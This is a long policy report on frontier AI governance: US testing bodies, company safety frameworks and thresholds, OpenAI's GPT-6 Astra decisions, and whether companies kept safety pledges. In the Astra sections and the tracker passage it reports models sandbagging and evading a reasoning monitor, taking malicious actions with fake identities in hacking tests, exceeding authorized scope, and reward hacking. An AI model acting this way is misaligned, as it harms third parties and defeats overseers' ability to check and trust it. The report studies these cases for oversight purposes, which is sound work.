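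The Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan policy group, objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for trusted partners, so a small electricity company can't tell whether it qualifies for early access to a tool that could help it find its own weaknesses.

The group's proposed remedy would keep the tests secret. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already do classified work for the agencies involved and don't depend on money from AI developers. They could check the NSA's assessments, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add cost and take up time in a window of at most 30 days, but it may let the government keep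 its tests secret while giving others some reason to trust them.

### Who runs the American center

While the White House was building its framework, the center that does much of the government's testing kept losing its leaders. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days, according to AP. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the three new testing agreements in May and resigned after a few months in the job. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

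The center also stopped publishing some of its work. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had issued a directive about the center's public reports. The Journal linked the directive to fears that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

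The halt was not total, as the assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, after the directive. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which the center, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published on October 16. One practice is to start or resume a training run only when the company's leadership is satisfied with its risk assessment. The guidance also defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. Companies can use advice like this, but the public can't learn from it how a particular American model performed. Without the center's reports, people have to rely more on the developer's own account.

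In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

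Critics worry that political control could let officials change or suppress the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On a more favorable reading, working near the president could bring more attention and perhaps more money to a tiny office that is easy to ignore three levels down in the Commerce Department. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

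Both readings could be right, since the center could gain influence inside the government while losing its freedom to report to the public. The British experience suggests that other things matter besides distance from ministers. UK AISI also belongs to a government department, but it has a permanent director who answers questions from Parliament, and it still publishes results.

The 2026 Accord makes the center's role even less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are to set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that the center can test for threats that only people with security clearances know about. Private auditors would find that hard to replicate, but the center would need enough staff.

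## Who decides when a model is too dangerous to release?

The company that built the model decides, using a safety framework it usually wrote itself. Governments can test the model and pressure its developer, but in the United States the company doesn't need official approval to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level in its framework, and released the model two days later with some of its abilities restricted.

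### How a safety framework works

A framework links a kind of harm to something the company can measure, and then to something it has to do. The table uses OpenAI's rules for cyberattacks as an example. It draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and, for the last row, the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Part of the framework | OpenAI's version for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Risk area | Cybersecurity |
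| Capability to measure | Finding unknown software flaws and building working attacks on them |
| Threshold ("Critical") | The model does this against many well-protected real systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal |
| Safeguards | Protection against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release |
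| Rule if the safeguards aren't ready | Halt further development |

Some frameworks add an earlier warning. Zhang and colleagues describe one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop its development or release. The gap gives a developer time to build safeguards before they are needed. OpenAI's High level, one step below Critical, can serve a similar purpose.

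A threshold is written in words, so a company also needs tests to show whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model released in September, describes four such tests for the High threshold in biology. That threshold concerns whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. One test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, which it estimated would beat 80% of them, and Astra scored about 56%.

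How a company scores answers can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Another test had 60 questions on practical know-how relevant to making biological threats. The pass mark was 80%, and Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI chose the cautious approach of counting refusals as correct answers, so that a model can't look harmless just because it declined to help. This raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

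The Critical threshold in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, is much less settled. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for this level with three new ones. It said the new pass marks were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four current tests and far short on the two retired ones, so changing the tests didn't change the result. Few outsiders can check such choices. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that its author lacks the expertise to judge the new tests or say where the threshold should be.

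The tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it deliberately underperformed on its real tests, but they make a low score on any dangerous-capability test less reassuring.

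Every threshold also depends on how much harm a company is willing to risk, which varies between companies. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the twelve companies in the study defined its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and its probability.

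Two companies could publish the same definition of severe harm but accept very different probabilities of it. Suppose both want to prevent an attack that would kill 5,000 people, but one accepts a 1% chance of it each year and the other a 0.001% chance. The first is accepting an average of 50 deaths a year, and the second 0.05.

### What governments have contributed to the thresholds

In the text of the Seoul commitments that AGORA reproduces, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They agreed to define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

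The published frameworks contain little sign of government input. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning two non-government sources, research and information shared through industry forums. Officials may have commented in private, and "as appropriate" allows a company to decide that it didn't need their views. But the frameworks don't show whether any government considered a threshold too high.

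Companies did somewhat better at giving examples. Meta's framework lists outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI describes five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with an AI model's help. These examples are specific enough for officials to dispute.

The US government has since set its own threshold, an NSA test for what counts as a "covered frontier model". Companies don't have to use it in their frameworks, and because the test is classified, outsiders can't compare it with the companies' own thresholds.

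### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

The research organization SaferAI studied the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built over decades. The percentages don't measure the share of its risks that a company controls.

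The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. This may be a more useful number because each practice already appears in at least one framework, so a low-scoring company can't easily claim that it is impossible to write down. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%, even though a company can make governance changes such as appointing a risk committee without any scientific advance.

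The scores were low partly because the wording was discretionary. A company that says it "may" do something gets less credit than one that says it "will". xAI, for instance, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI would decide what is justifiable, so it could keep the system running without breaking its commitment. Google DeepMind's framework lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model reaches a threshold for misuse.

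Companies have a reasonable motive for writing this way. They are making rules for models that don't exist yet, and a very specific promise might commit them to a safeguard that turns out not to work. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but they object that outsiders can't assess a safeguard in advance if the company will choose it only after the danger appears.

Some frameworks also measure a model's risk against what competitors have done. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Meta's promise to stop applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

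This makes sense when a single company is considering a single release. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for an attack, withholding another model with the same instructions may protect few people. But suppose one developer weakens its safeguards, a second matches it, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Each adds only a little risk relative to the others, but all three end up with weaker safeguards than they started with. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry.

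The study measures what companies wrote, which may not match what they do. A developer with careful internal procedures might publish little about them, while another might publish promises it doesn't keep. The study also checked whether a process existed without judging its quality, so a company could score well for having a threshold too high to catch anything dangerous.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of safety practices, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had written more explicit commitments, but that isn't good evidence that it was the safer company.

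### Who decides inside the company

Most of the frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this criterion. The table lists some of the people and bodies involved, which Stelling and colleagues identified in the frameworks.

| Company | Who decides, advises or receives the results |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, which can also decide without it; a board committee can reverse the decision |
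| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports |
| G42 | A governance board made up of two officials for responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee makes the final decision |
| Amazon | Testers report a crossed threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers |
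| Cohere | The chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist |

A clear procedure doesn't make the decision independent. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive whose main job is risk, and seven scored 0% for internal audits of how they manage AI risks. At most of them, therefore, nobody has both a defined role and enough authority to argue against executives who want to launch a product. OpenAI has one of the stronger arrangements because its board committee can overrule management, but that power matters only if the committee uses it to stop a launch that the company's leaders support.

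### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on testing.

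OpenAI had already slowed down after the Hugging Face attack in July, which did not involve Astra. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on August 18 and said OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

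OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watched. If the monitors raised a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. It had also turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control. Astra got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor,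 GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI said in the same post that it considered the safeguards good enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as software that detects suspicious requests, to stop the rest.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The restriction also hindered defenders, because the same abilities can help them find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

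OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Its announcements of August 7 and September 1 use "we" throughout and don't name the people who approved the release or mention a vote by the board committee. Outsiders can't tell from them whether anyone inside the company objected.

The framework did influence OpenAI's actions. The company published the first version in December 2023, well before any model came close to this level. When Astra came close, OpenAI accepted delays, spent computing power on monitoring and told the public about a worrying result it could have kept private.

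But the order of events also worked in OpenAI's favor. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework committed the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level. In August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. By the time it declared that Astra had reached the level, it also judged the safeguards ready. This may simply reflect how long the tests took, but a company that decides when a model has crossed a threshold also decides when its duty to halt begins.

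The safeguards were also new. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI's framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI seems to have worked out much of the Critical standard while preparing to release the first model that had to meet it.

### What government testers contributed

The British government's testers found a problem that had not shown up in one of OpenAI's main tests. In that test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while its predecessor did in about 55% of runs at the highest reasoning setting.

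UK AISI ran a different test, using simulated hacking contests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project and invented fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

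These attacks reached no real systems, and Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation. It might behave better if it believed the targets were real. UK AISI was still investigating this, and pointed out that in real incidents, models from other companies had taken forbidden actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

The institute also ran out of time to complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving as an agent, the situation that matters most for a model with these hacking abilities. It did find that Astra could solve much harder math problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less to check when the model doesn't need to write it down. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it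 saw were not strong evidence about how reliably Astra acts as intended.

OpenAI published these findings and limitations in its system card, so the British testers gave the public a fuller picture than OpenAI's own tests would have. It is unclear whether their work changed the safeguards or the release date. The American contribution is even harder to judge, because OpenAI submitted Astra under the White House framework, which doesn't require anyone to publish results.

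### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved a public release planned for October 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. The reported reason was the company's own test results, not a government order.

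This decision suggests that a company can hold back an important product even when no law requires it. But it came after months of incidents involving AI agents, and the news broke the day before the White House lunch. Another escape then would have seriously harmed OpenAI, so its commercial interests and its safety rules may both have favored holding the product back. The two might conflict in a year with fewer incidents.

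Unlike its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed on behavior. The earlier Astra crossed the highest threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI released it because it trusted the model's behavior and the safeguards around it. A capability threshold alone can't detect a behavioral failure, and a weaker model that ignores its limits may be more dangerous to release than a stronger one that respects them. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

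### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic once made one of the industry's firmest promises. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't meet its own standard. Its commitment on models already in use was weaker, and a clause about competitors might have let it set its promise aside.

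Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around what it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It dropped the general promise to pause, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) covered the change.

The argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while its rivals continue, one of them will still develop the dangerous capability, possibly with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose money and researchers it could have used for safety work. On this view, a pause by one company helps only if that company is far enough ahead for its pause to delay the technology.

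The objection is that every developer can use the same argument. If all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, none would have to pause. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the promise would not apply when it was most needed. Stelling and colleagues' warning about standards that depend on competitors also applies, although they completed their assessment before Anthropic published the new policy.

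OpenAI's experience in August weakens the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind. It paused some of its most important training for two weeks while its rivals remained free to continue, and still released a leading model in September. But two weeks is short, and OpenAI could expect to resume once it had repaired its systems. A company that did not know how to make its model safe might have to pause for months or years, and Anthropic's original promise was meant for that situation.

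Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch in June 2026. It is unclear why, or whether a government took part, so the suspension can't count as evidence that either the company's own rules or official pressure worked.

In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to coordinate its pace. His request is consistent with the revised policy, because a pause that all the leading developers join doesn't hand the lead to any of them. Each developer would also need a way to check that the others had stopped, which no company's framework can supply.

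## Have companies kept their promises?

Companies have kept some of their promises, most reliably those that also help them sell products, and have missed at least one deadline they set. People outside the companies can't tell whether many of the other promises have been kept. The most thorough check covers the 2023 White House commitments and uses evidence only through the end of 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

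The 2023 text doesn't say how much a company has to do to satisfy it. Wang and colleagues therefore took phrases from the eight commitments word for word and turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. The red-teaming commitment became three:

| Indicator | Wording it comes from | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The company commits to internal testing for misuse, social harms and national security risks | 7 |
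| External red-teaming | The testing draws on independent experts for all major releases in scope | 8 |
| Coverage of risks | The testing gives significant attention to every listed danger, from biological weapons to self-copying | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

Google and Meta met the first two indicators and missed the third, so each scored 67% on red-teaming. Microsoft got credit only for internal testing and scored 33%.

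The researchers looked at what each company had published itself by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

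Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's headline average for this area is 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. In its detailed table, however, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove a breach, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might restrict access to its model weights to a few engineers and have good security reasons for not publishing the details. Still, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

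Some of the high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them don't make models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with groups that fight child abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers knew about this conflict, but their rule was to credit any constructive step.

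The researchers were less generous when what a company said it had done didn't match what it had promised. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting security flaws toward the commitment on outside reporting, but hadn't said the rewards covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

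### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, because the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet their commitments. But the members might have scored just as well without the Forum, because they are among the richest AI developers, with large safety and policy teams and many more documents for a researcher to find.

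The scoring also favored members slightly. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and Forum membership was the main way to earn that point. That indicator is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains very little of the gap.

Early signatories also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. But the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%, so the data can't separate the effects of signing early, joining the Forum, and being a large developer.

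### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. By the time the Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025, twenty companies had signed. Ten of them had published a finished framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, shows the same 11 companies and names Nvidia among those that had not yet published one.

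Nvidia later published one, which brought the total to 12, and it was still 12 in December 2025. By then METR listed six signatories with no framework:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarized how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March, METR (2025) called these "similar documents", but it doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks in its list. Zhang and colleagues also don't count them, and conclude that eight of the 20 signatories failed to honor the commitment.

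The December 2025 count appears to be the latest to cover all 20 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, checked seven of them. Five had published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not, more than a year after the deadline.

Sixty percent of the signatories kept their promise to publish a framework, or seventy percent on a generous reading. They include most of the leading Western developers, which matters more for safety than the count suggests. But publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vaguely worded to determine whether a company had kept them. The 2026 index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is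 based on its own answer to a survey.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on March 25, 2025. Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and anyone with a free account could use it within days. Google published the first model card for it, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on April 16. Critics found the card lacking in detail, and Google published a fuller version later that month.

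In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organized the letter. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports and to name the outsiders who test its models.

Google had said in the spring that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It had also said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available, which it did in June. Google replied to the parliamentarians that it was meeting its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

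Google has a defense based on the wording alone. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments. But the text set a deadline only for the safety framework, which Google published on time, and not for reports on individual models.

The "experimental" label is a much weaker defense. A model can give dangerous help to anyone who has access to it, whatever the company calls the release. If the label postpones the duty to report, a company can choose when that duty begins. For three weeks, outside researchers could use the model but couldn't read Google's test results. The delay failed to serve the promise's purpose, though it probably wasn't a clear breach of its wording.

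### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's case is simpler because the company set the date itself. It published its draft framework on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to unspecified future models that the company wasn't yet developing. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months.

xAI missed its May 10 deadline for a revised version and didn't acknowledge this on its official channels. In July, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a public safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic openly criticized the company. The closest thing to a response came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but didn't give the results. xAI published its finished framework on August 20, more than three months late.

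It is debatable whether xAI's draft met the Seoul deadline, since it excluded all of the company's current models and so couldn't do much to control their risks. xAI plainly broke its three-month promise. Critics could prove this only because xAI had given a date, and any lapse by Google was far harder to show. They could do little more than complain, and xAI launched its next model in the meantime.

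### The newest ratings

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a panel of seven outside experts. The table compares the results with those in its *AI Safety Index* from December 2025. Scores are on the American grading scale, where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
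| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's lower grade means little because its score fell by only 0.03, which was enough to cross a grade boundary. xAI's score fell much more. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI for deciding about release when a threshold is crossed. Part of the change since December may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

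These grades measure safety practices in general, so a company could score badly without having broken a promise. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The details about each company are more useful than the grades for judging whether it kept its promises. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. In 2023 it had promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. It can do that without a written rule, but whoever is in charge at the time would then decide whether to share the information.

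Companies have also made some progress on sharing information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies or what they had shared.

The most serious finding, from the 2026 index, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

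A company can avoid technically breaking a promise by rewriting it before having to act on it. The Seoul text allows publicly explained changes, but its clause against developing or deploying a model with intolerable risks makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic's new condition for pausing is hard to reconcile with that clause. Anthropic could correctly reply that each company sets its own thresholds, but the clause would then have very little force.

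A newer tracker, launched by the start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, uses 17 tests to rate how models behave. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would help if someone with no ties to OpenAI repeated the tests.

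The 2023, Seoul and Accord texts set no limit on reward hacking, so even a rate of 62.8% does not violate them. Such results could still help to check compliance with the Accord, whose signatories promised controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. If a model often exploits loopholes in a test, that is a reason to ask how well those controls work.

### The Accord by December 2026

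None of the six signatories appears to have announced an external auditor or a new board committee for the Accord by early December 2026. The deadlines they agreed with officials had not yet passed, so this is not a breach.

Even after those dates, it may be hard to tell who has complied. In CNA's list of the milestones, the companies agreed to announce only a process for introducing internal controls. They agreed to hire an auditor but did not agree to name it, so a company could meet or miss the deadline without telling anyone.

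The auditor's job has also become less clear. The Accord called for an audit of a company's controls, but the White House's December statement describes the job as monitoring "model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. The difference matters because checks on companies' management did not reduce accidents in the chemical industry. The first published contract or audit report would show whether the companies had adopted an audit of controls or tests of the models.

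Some signatories also had similar arrangements before September. OpenAI already had a board committee that could reverse its leaders' decisions on safety, and Anthropic's safety framework committed it to third-party audits. If either company reports in January that it has complied, that alone will not show whether it has added anything to these arrangements.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Wang and colleagues recorded what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but did not establish what they would have done without signing. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which the researchers note companies have a commercial reason to advertise. Only Anthropic and Palantir got credit for a program to detect insider threats, which costs money and attracts few customers. One would expect these results if companies mainly did what already suited them, but also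 if they all kept their promises and published only the flattering parts.

The Seoul frameworks give better evidence because their dates are known. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit, so the Seoul promise can't have caused them. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the week before the deadline, which is hard to explain without the promise. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but the promise very probably made them do it sooner.

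The Seoul promise probably affected whether companies wrote a safety framework more than how they behaved. xAI met the deadline with a draft that didn't apply to its existing models, and Mistral and Zhipu published nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and had no published framework in June 2026 either, but two companies are too few to compare with the signatories, especially since both work under Chinese rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, so nobody can credit the Seoul promise alone if developers keep doing so.

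It can also be hard to tell whether a company is following its safety framework or obeying a government order. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department had ordered the suspension under an export-control directive.

A stronger test would need a starting point and a comparison group, as the studies of the chemical industry had. Researchers could use the same 30 indicators to score what signatories had published by June 2023, before anyone signed, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. Suppose, for illustration, that signatories rose from 30% to 53% by the end of 2024 while the others rose from 20% to 35%. Signatories would have gained 23 points and the others 15, so the promise might account for the 8-point difference. That estimate assumes that, without the promise, both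 groups would have improved by the same amount. It would be too low if the companies that didn't sign copied those that did.

Internal documents could help show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A budget for outside testers dated May 2023 would suggest that a company had planned the work before it promised anything, while an August 2023 memo in which staff requested the same budget because of the White House commitments would suggest that the commitments prompted the work. Companies rarely release such documents, but courts and legislative committees can sometimes demand them, and former employees can describe what happened. The six-month progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommend would be an easier source, since they are meant partly to clarify what each company changed because of the commitment.

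With the Accord, researchers can collect this evidence as events happen. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to let in outside evaluators, so if they appoint auditors, that will be weak evidence of the Accord's effect. If Meta, Nvidia and xAI hire credible auditors during 2027 and the non-signatories Microsoft and Amazon do not, the Accord probably made a difference, unless a new law or another incident gave the signatories a separate reason to act.

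## When does the law give a voluntary promise force?

A voluntary promise gains legal force when a company that breaks it also breaks a law. Some of these laws, such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, deal specifically with AI. Others are much older rules against deceiving customers and investors, and California used one of them to sue OpenAI in November 2026. Legislators have also tried to make outside audits compulsory. Competition law, by contrast, makes some promises between rival companies illegal.

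### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and carry out a safety framework, and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments.

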